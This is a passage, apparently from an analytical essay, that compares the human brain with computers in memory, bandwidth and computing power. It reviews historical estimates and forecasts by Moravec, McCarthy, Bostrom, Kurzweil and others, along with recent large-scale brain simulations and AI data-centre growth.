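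AI companies avoid much of this waste by serving many people at once. The chip fetches a weight once and applies it to a few hundred people's inputs before fetching the next. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, but nobody gets an answer sooner, and the machine still needs enough memory to hold all the weights.

A synapse both stores its weight and applies it when a spike arrives, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that an ordinary computer, which keeps memory and processing separate, might need considerably more resources to do the same job.

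Memory and speed used to grow together. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that the first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second, while the supercomputers of 1990 had a billion bytes and did a billion calculations a second. At that ratio, a computer takes about a second to go through its whole memory. Moravec thought customers kept the ratio steady by buying more of whichever they lacked. The first Macintosh, in 1984, ran half a million instructions per second and had an eighth of a megabyte of memory. People found it fast, but it could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow.

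By Moravec's ratio, a machine that does 10^15 operations a second should have 10^15 bytes of memory. An H100 has about 12,000 times less. Moravec allowed for exceptions, such as audio and video processors, and AI chips grew out of graphics processors (GPUs). Even so, the H100's small memory makes its arithmetic speed a poor guide to how much of a brain it could hold.

### How much a brain stores

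Most neuroscientists think the brain stores what it learns mainly in its synapses, though some argue for other places, such as gene activity. Moravec assumed that each synapse can be in enough different states to hold one byte. With 10^14 synapses, the brain would hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. He noted that the ratio of this memory to his estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 instructions a second, is the same as in computers. The match is weak evidence, because one byte per synapse was a convenient guess.

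The neuroscientist Thomas Bartol and colleagues based their estimate on measurements of pairs of synapses joining the same axon to the same dendrite in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes, so a difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. For 10^14 synapses, that is about 59 terabytes, a little over half of Moravec's figure. The sample came from one small piece of tissue, and size is an indirect measure of strength, but the result suggests that Moravec's guess was reasonable. Carlsmith's upper count of 10^15 synapses would raise both totals tenfold.

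Neither total includes the wiring. A brain simulation must also specify which neurons each synapse joins, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, several times as many as recording the synapse's strength. Izhikevich, whose neuron model Carlsmith used in his estimates, once simulated a whole brain and found that the synaptic weights would need 10,000 terabytes of memory. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time-step.

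Byrnes gets a far smaller figure by estimating how much a person knows. He starts with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and he guesses that they would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much as any human about subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology, which puts a person's knowledge of them at one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store this kind of knowledge, so he puts the whole cortex at no more than about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10^11 bits. Someone would reach that amount by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, and Byrnes suspects that even this rate is too high.

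One objection is that much of what people know, such as how things look and how to move, never appears in text. Byrnes replies that AI models already do decently at recognising speech, interpreting images and controlling robots, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. But decent performance may be too low a standard, since the question is what it takes to match a person.

Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory who reportedly memorised about 9,000 books, is a harder case. At a megabyte each, those books would take up 9 gigabytes, nearly all the memory Byrnes allows for a brain. Text compresses well, so Peek's case doesn't refute the estimate, but it makes the estimate look less generous. Byrnes later discussed raising his figure to 100 gigabytes and thought this would change little in his argument.

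NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip released in 2025, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and a rack of 72 has about 21 terabytes. The table shows how many of them each estimate would fill.

| Estimate | Memory | Blackwell Ultra chips | Racks of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, weights for a simulation | 10,000 terabytes | about 35,000 | about 480 |
| Moravec, one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | about 350 | about 5 |
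| Bartol and colleagues, 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 terabytes | about 200 | about 3 |
| Byrnes, learned information | 10 gigabytes | less than a twentieth of one | about 1/2,000 of one |

### How much of that an AI system needs

Moravec's and Bartol's figures are for what the synapses could hold, while Byrnes estimates what would be left after removing all the repetition. His figure is equivalent to about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and he gives several reasons why it could be so low. The visual cortex contains hundreds of thousands of small patches that each handle a tiny part of the view, and each patch probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. And in one model of cortical neurons, it takes about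 ten neighbouring synapses to make one working connection.

A program that imitates the brain synapse by synapse can't take advantage of any of this, because it must store every synapse and the wiring. An AI system that does the same work in its own way only has to store its own parameters, so Byrnes's figure is more relevant to it.

However, the brain's spare capacity may help it learn. Critics of Byrnes argue that a large network learns more from each example than a small one, and people learn language from far less text than language models need. If the extra synapses are the reason, a machine that learned as quickly as a person might need much more than 10 gigabytes, even if its final knowledge would fit in that space. Byrnes doubts that this could justify a thousandfold excess. He suspects that if a network can be compressed by 99.9%, programmers could find a way to run and train the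 compressed version directly. Nobody has shown this for anything like a brain, and I give the critics' argument more weight for learning than for running a finished system.

GPT-3 provides some evidence of how much memory a finished system needs. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 350 gigabytes, which could fit in the memory of two Blackwell Ultras and is 35 times Byrnes's figure for a person but less than a hundredth of Moravec's.

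The system also has to read its memory quickly enough. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes has in mind, moves about 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to read 10 gigabytes 100 times. He thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, especially because people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. For example, someone can look at a painting without noticing that it resembles a drawing they once made, then see the resemblance as soon as a friend mentions the drawing.

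A program that works synapse by synapse and reads 100 terabytes 100 times a second would need the combined memory bandwidth of about 3,000 H100s. If it read only the synapses that spikes had just reached, at one byte each, the bandwidth of 3 to 30 H100s would be enough in principle. But storing the synapses would still take 1,250 H100s, and because chips fetch memory in blocks, a program that reads single bytes from scattered places wastes most of what it fetches.

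### Counting messages instead of operations

Large computers also lose time passing data between their processors. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they move information internally, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The measure comes from Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers in which each machine builds a huge random network of points and links, then starts at one point and follows the links outwards until it has reached every point it can. The task involves little arithmetic, so the score depends on how fast the machine can look up scattered items and send them between processors.

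A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts treats each synapse as a link and each spike that crosses it as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that communication limits the brain. As a computer grows, the number of connections it needs rises faster than the number of processors. A rough calculation from Lennie's figures suggests that the brain spends at least a tenth of its energy on sending signals. Axons make up a substantial part of its mass. Spikes are also easier to count than "operations", because counting them doesn't require deciding how much arithmetic each spike represents.

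I don't think the result is very independent of estimates of the brain's arithmetic, though AI Impacts calls it a relatively independent complement to them. Carlsmith also starts by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, so an error in either number would affect both estimates. TEPS does add a different way of measuring the computers.

In November 2014, the fastest machine on the Graph500 list was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range. AI Impacts calculated that matching a brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time.

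In November 2025, NVIDIA took first place with about 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 H100s. That is 17 times Sequoia's score and well into the upper half of the brain's range. At that cluster's rate of about 5 × 10^10 TEPS per H100, matching a brain would take between 360 and 13,000 of them. By Carlsmith's best guess, one H100 can do enough arithmetic to match a brain. The chip counts based on TEPS are probably somewhat too high, because a smaller cluster would lose less time to its network. Even so, communication looks like a much harder requirement than arithmetic for a machine that has to pass on every spike.

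The comparison is loose in other ways. Points in the Graph500 network have 32 links on average, while AI Impacts puts a neuron's connections at several thousand. The test's links are also random, which makes them especially hard to follow, whereas many of the brain's connections are short. The timing of a spike may carry extra information, though one AI Impacts researcher expected this to make less than a factor of two difference. AI Impacts interprets the figure as the minimum for simulating a brain's connections and firing, but an AI system that doesn't pass spikes could need far less.

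### What holds up brain simulations

Neuroscientists face all these limits when they simulate large networks of neurons. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The neurons were simple ones that add up their inputs, slowly leak charge and fire at a threshold. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak.

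Much of the difficulty was in sending spikes. The program ran as nearly 300,000 processes, each of which sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. A typical message was only 357 bytes long, but the network works efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way. Because spikes take time to travel along real axons, the program could also send many messages before they were due. The complete program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard methods.

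Memory was the other problem. When a spike arrives, the processor has to look up synapses scattered across memory and does very little arithmetic on each, so it spends most of its time waiting. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, with about 2,700 terabytes of memory in total, 27 times Moravec's estimate for a brain. Feng and colleagues also developed a way to recreate synapses from random numbers as spikes arrive. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test. Recreating synapses works because the model draws its connections at random and never changes them. It would not work for a brain that had learned something, because what it learned would be in the particular strengths of its synapses.

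Germany's JUPITER supercomputer may be able to hold a model the size of the human cortex, with each synapse stored individually. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that JUPITER has room for 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. This is a projection, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports it as already demonstrated. The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine. They estimated the memory that larger networks would need by having a few processes build their own shares of one without running it.

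Feng and colleagues report that an earlier model, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), later reached 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Golosio and colleagues note that the model doesn't store individual synapses.

Researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a much smaller brain in much more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes their model of a mouse's whole cortex, run on Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model divides each neuron's branches into compartments and follows the electrical signals through them. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

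The table compares this run with others. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the figures for the K computer, an older Japanese machine, and JARA's *Ready for Exascale* gives those for JUQUEEN, a German one.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | about 41 minutes |
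| Network on JUQUEEN | 520 million | 5.8 trillion | JUQUEEN | 28.5 minutes, later 5.2 |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | about 32 seconds |
| Macaque visual areas, simple neurons | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 seconds |
| Human brain, simple neurons | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not reported |

Feng and colleagues report that their runs took about 48 minutes, but not how much brain activity the runs covered, so readers can't work out from the paper how far the runs were from real time.

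These speeds are a poor guide to the hardware needed to match a brain's abilities. The mouse and macaque models have almost the same number of synapses, yet Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model on 32 GPUs twice as fast as the mouse model ran on most of Fugaku. Much of the difference comes from how much biology each model includes. The mouse simulation took 32 seconds at about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s to simulate one second of activity, which is more than 2 × 10^17 operations. Even Carlsmith's most generous estimates for signalling, firing and learning would add up to less than 2 × 10^13 operations per second for a brain of that size. If he is right, over 99.9% of the computation simulated detail that the mouse's abilities don't depend on.

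Software makes a large difference too. The JUQUEEN simulation became more than five times as fast on the same machine when its programmers improved how it stored data. Simulations also leave most of a computer's arithmetic capacity unused, so dividing the computer's peak speed by the simulation's speed relative to real time greatly overstates the arithmetic needed.

These simulations also don't perform the tasks that make a brain useful. The simulated mouse cortex was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's release of the same title, and the macaque model reproduces the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys. LineShine's simulated human brain was also at rest, in both its healthy and epileptic versions, and its synapses couldn't change through learning. By contrast, GPT-3 could write a passable essay with weights that fit on five H100s.

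## How far short of the brain did AI's computers fall in the twentieth century?

Computers in the twentieth century had far less memory and computing power than a brain. Researchers disagreed about how large the gap was and whether it explained AI's slow progress.

### Early comparisons

In a 1947 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing guessed that a human brain stores about ten billion bits. The ACE, a computer he had designed, would hold only about 200,000 bits, one fifty-thousandth as much, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*.

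By 1950 Turing thought the gap that mattered was much smaller. Estimates of the brain's memory then ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He preferred the low end and supposed that most of this memory held visual impressions. He thought a machine would probably need no more than 10^9 bits to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and engineers could already build one with 10^7. He saw no need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. He thought the hard part was writing the program, since he wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write 10^9.

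His remark compares the speed of a single computer part with that of a single nerve cell, but a brain has vastly more cells than those computers had parts. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch also said nerve cells were about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes, the switches in early computers, but he added that the cells were far smaller and used far less energy.

In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann judged tubes and transistors to be 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons. But a large machine of the time had only 3,000 to 30,000 of these parts, while a brain has 86 billion neurons. If a tube's switching counts for as much as a neuron's firing, the brain was roughly 30 to 3,000 times as powerful as such a machine. This comparison is crude and assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it can, but it shows how a brain can be fast even though its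 parts are slow. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) explains that a computer of the usual design, built from parts as slow as neurons, would take eons over calculations that a brain does routinely. The brain can do them because huge numbers of neurons work at once.

### McCarthy against Moravec

In the 1970s John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec came to believe that existing computers were not powerful enough, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

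In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec described trying to make a computer steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, to tell whether a change had helped. Some promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so he couldn't reasonably try them. He thought other researchers had "swept under the rug" the possibility that their computers were far too weak, partly because admitting it could make AI look impractical and cost them funding.

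Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, calculated in two ways that a brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. In one calculation, he estimated that the human visual system applies the equivalent of a thousand simple operations to a million-point image ten times a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds for a single such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure to roughly 100,000, because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

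For the other calculation, Moravec measured how many different states a system could reach in a second. He assumed that each of 40 billion neurons could fire or not fire in any millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits a second. The PDP-10 reached at most about 10^7. The assumption strongly favors the brain, since by Carlsmith's later figures an average neuron fires at most once a second. Moravec admitted that the comparison also understates what the computer's hardware could do. If engineers could rewire a processor's 100,000 or so switching devices for each new task, the same hardware might handle 10^12 bits a second, a fortieth of his figure for the brain, though programming it would take much longer.

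He compared AI to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. In the same way, faster computers would let researchers try crude methods first and then refine the ones that worked.

McCarthy replied within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that even a billion times the processing power might not be enough with the ideas AI then had, while existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could put one picture through all thousand operations in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if Moravec lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate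 the solution slowly.

This is a good argument against the idea that vision needed only faster machines, because Moravec had no such program to run. But it doesn't address his complaint that slow machines kept him from finding one. Finding one takes many trials, and each of his took hours. McCarthy partly conceded the point when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

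Neither man changed his mind. McCarthy, in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec, in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), accepted that this view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. An AI researcher quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) sided with Moravec after a simple system trained with far more computing power beat his own carefully designed one in 2021.

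### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computing became much cheaper over these decades, but AI researchers' machines hardly became faster. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. The power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). The table shows the machines AI researchers commonly used.

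| Period | Typical machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
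| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1997 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS |

As computer prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people. The US government funded AI generously after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, but military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and the number of research groups later grew. Moravec also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

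By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost so little that researchers had no reason to look for a cheaper one, and further hardware progress finally gave them more speed. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and over 100 in 1997.

By then Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS, a figure he had scaled up from the retina. The gap was therefore:

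- in 1990, 100 million ÷ 1 = 10^8
- in 1997, 100 million ÷ 100 = 10^6

He had also put the gap at a factor of a million in 1976. AI's computers had become a hundred times faster since then, but his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold too.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power also give a very large gap. Grace quotes a rule of thumb from Sandberg and Bostrom that a 1-MIPS machine does about 2.3 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is more than 400 million times that, and even the bottom of his range, 10^13 FLOP/s, is more than four million times that.

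Several researchers often shared a PDP-10 at once, which left each of them about a tenth of its power. Moravec estimated that the more convenient programming languages cut this by another factor of ten to a hundred.

### Worms, houseflies and guppies

Moravec often compared computers with animals. At his rate of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, a 100-MIPS computer, like the one in the self-driving vehicle Navlab, matches the 100,000 neurons of a housefly. A 1-MIPS computer matches about 1,000 neurons, which Moravec had described in the 1970s as enough for a slug or a worm.

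In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that the best robots of the day resembled the simpler invertebrates, and that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like ones possible. In 2004 he rated vehicles that navigated by sight, using about a billion operations a second, as equal to a guppy.

The comparisons with animals apply only to computing power. Personal computers with as much computing power as a housefly could read printed text, which no housefly can do.

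Certain abilities appeared as machines reached certain speeds, which is better evidence that hardware had held AI back. Moravec reported that programs could follow a white line in live video at 1 MIPS, track complex patches of grey at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when 10-MIPS computers became widely available. Programmers had hand-designed most of the features these programs looked for, but above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

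Speech recognition developed in a similar way. In 1992 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech, so faster hardware wasn't the only change.

### Deep Blue

Chess programs were the most visible exception to the plateau, because computer companies lent their best machines in return for publicity. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as the ones earlier chess programs had used.

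Twenty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had won their first match in 1996. It had 256 chips built for chess and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec worked out its speed as follows:

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions ≈ 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 3 million MIPS

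Deep Blue had this power only when playing chess. Its general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS, according to *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (Moravec, 1998).

Three million MIPS is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the close match as support for his estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov applied to chess, and a tenth or a thousandth would have been about as plausible.

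McCarthy thought that chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and that Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as a better method would need. He expected that programmers who better understood how humans play chess would match human players with far less. If he was right, Deep Blue's speed reflects its designers' choice of method and is weak evidence about the brain.

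### How Moravec's forecast moved

Moravec made his first estimate in 1974 by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations a second. AI researchers' computers did about 10^6, and he remembers that people found the estimate "horribly pessimistic". He was hopeful because Intel had begun to put a whole computer on a chip, and he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could link a million of these chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

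In his 1976 essay, Moravec was even more optimistic about price. At the time, $1,000 already bought a machine nearly as powerful as a PDP-10. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines.

Nobody started a project on the scale of Apollo for AI. By the end of the 1970s, Hans Moravec thought that an effort like those of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he recalculated the computing power needed to match the brain for his book *Mind Children*. This time he scaled up the work that the retina does by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 operations a second. He predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030.

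In the 1990s, for his book *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the figure to 10^14. The cost of computing had also begun to fall faster, so he now expected a $1,000 computer to be powerful enough in the 2020s. By 2009, as Grace notes, he believed costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and he expected it to take another 20 or 30 years.

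Between 1974 and the late 1990s, his predicted date moved from about 1984 to the 2020s. His larger estimate of the brain's computing power explains only part of this. In the 1970s he expected the price of computing to fall tenfold every five years, and at that rate a hundredfold increase in the requirement adds ten years. He also lowered the price he assumed for the machine from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of a few million, which adds more than thirty years. He had come to think that nobody would spend even tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person could do, when scientists needed such machines for physical simulations.

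### Other forecasts

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used two estimates. The lower was Moravec's 10^14 operations a second. The higher was for a computer that simulated every neuron:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17

In December 1997, when he made the forecast, the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, as he assumed, the best supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines of that power. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed a slower doubling time of two years and still expected the best supercomputer to reach the higher figure before 2019.

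His figure of 100 signals a second is at least a hundred times the firing rates Carlsmith later considered likely. With Carlsmith's rates, the same multiplication gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts for personal computers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he thought 10^16 would be enough and kept roughly the same date. Halving the figure made little difference to the forecast because he assumed computers would double in power about every year.

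In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to copy a brain, which takes more computing power than matching its abilities. They considered three levels of detail: a network of spiking neurons, the electrical activity within each neuron, and the cell's chemistry as well. For the network of spiking neurons, they estimated 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. Modelling the electrical activity within neurons would take 10,000 times as much computation but add only 14 years on the supercomputer trend. Uncertainty about prices therefore affected these dates at least as much as uncertainty about the brain.

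The table gives the price or machine that each forecaster had in mind, because the dates aren't comparable without it.

| Forecast | Estimate for the brain | Machine and price | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 operations per second | A million linked chips, a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, 1976 | A million PDP-10s | Many linked processors, $1 million | About 1986 |
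| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 operations per second | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 operations per second | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1997 | 10^14 instructions per second | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1997, lower estimate | 10^14 operations per second | Best supercomputer, at any price | 2004 to 2008 |
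| Bostrom, 1997, higher estimate | 10^17 operations per second | Best supercomputer, at any price | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, spiking neurons | 10^18 FLOP/s | $1 million | 2019 to 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 FLOP/s | $1 million | 2033 to 2068 |
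| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, cell chemistry | 10^25 FLOP/s | $1 million | 2044 to 2087 |
| Moravec, 2009 | 10^14 instructions per second | Home computer | About 2029 to 2039 |

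## When did hardware reach the brain's level, and at what price?

In November 2005, eWeek reported that IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. The machine ran at 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies an estimate of about 10^14 for the brain, close to Moravec's figure. Supercomputers didn't reach Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 until 2011, and single chips didn't reach it until more than ten years after that. The date when hardware matched the brain therefore depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power and which kind of machine are used.

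### The crossing dates

The table gives the year in which three kinds of machine first reached each estimate. The estimates run from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to 10^21, a level he thought a computer was unlikely to need.

| Estimate for the brain | Fastest supercomputer (64-bit, measured) | Single AI chip (peak, precision as given) | Largest AI data centre (16-bit peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 2002, Earth Simulator | 2016, P100 (16-bit) | Before August 2024 |
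| 10^14 FLOP/s | 2005, BlueGene/L | 2017, V100 (16-bit) | Before August 2024 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2008, Roadrunner | 2022, H100 (8-bit; 1% short at 16-bit) | Before August 2024 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 2011, K computer | 2024 or 2025, Blackwell and MI355X (4-bit) | Before August 2024 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2018, Summit | Not yet | Before August 2024 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | Not yet | Not yet | 2026 |

The supercomputer dates are the firmest because they come from the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which records the speed each machine sust 

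ained while solving a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Japan's Earth Simulator, installed in 2002, reached 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. BlueGene/L had reached 1.4 × 10^14 by TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), and Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was the first machine to pass 10^15, according to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008). Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in TOP500's *November 2011* (2011). LineShine, first in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), does 2.2 × 10^18, about 450 times less than the last row requires.

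Dates for single chips are harder to establish because chip makers tend to advertise speed at whichever precision is fastest. BOND, an investment firm, reproduces NVIDIA's comparison of the performance of a billion-dollar data centre with each generation of NVIDIA chips. Dividing each total by the number of chips gives about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip for 2016, 4 × 10^15 for 2022 and 2 × 10^16 for 2024. BOND presents the whole data centre's performance as having improved 225-fold.

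The 2022 figure matches the H100's 8-bit speed, doubled on the assumption that half the stored numbers are zero. The 2024 figure is probably based on the same assumption with 4-bit numbers, while the 2016 figure matches ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If so, a fair comparison at 16 bits would mean dividing the 2024 total by eight, and the data centre's improvement would be less than 30-fold.

AMD's MI355X, a rival chip, gives a similar result for the 10^16 row. Lux, a new American supercomputer, has just over 4,000 of them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) puts Lux's peak at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^19 for 4-bit numbers, or roughly 5 × 10^15 and 10^16 per chip.

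In the first four rows, a single chip reached each level 12 to 14 years after the best supercomputer, partly by using lower-precision arithmetic. At 64 bits, one H100 is less than twice as fast as the Earth Simulator was twenty years earlier. The lower precision may not matter for comparisons with the brain, since Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough to model a synapse. Four bits may not be enough, because Bartol's measurements suggest that a synapse's strength holds slightly more than four bits of information.

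Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centre at each date begins in August 2024, when Google's Papillion site led with 80,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits. AI companies must have passed the lower rows years before, since 10^17 FLOP/s takes only about a hundred H100s or a thousand V100s. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would have passed 10^21 FLOP/s around the middle of 2026 at 16 bits, and around the end of 2025 at 8 bits.

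The TOP500 no longer shows where most of the world's new computing power is. Only 27 new machines joined the list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that new hardware is going to AI data centres instead. The list's organisers agree that growth has moved to "AI factories", according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Forecasts that extend the TOP500 trend therefore leave out the largest machines now available to AI developers.

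### The largest data centre

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) names Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its peak speed at 16 bits is:

1.5 × 10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

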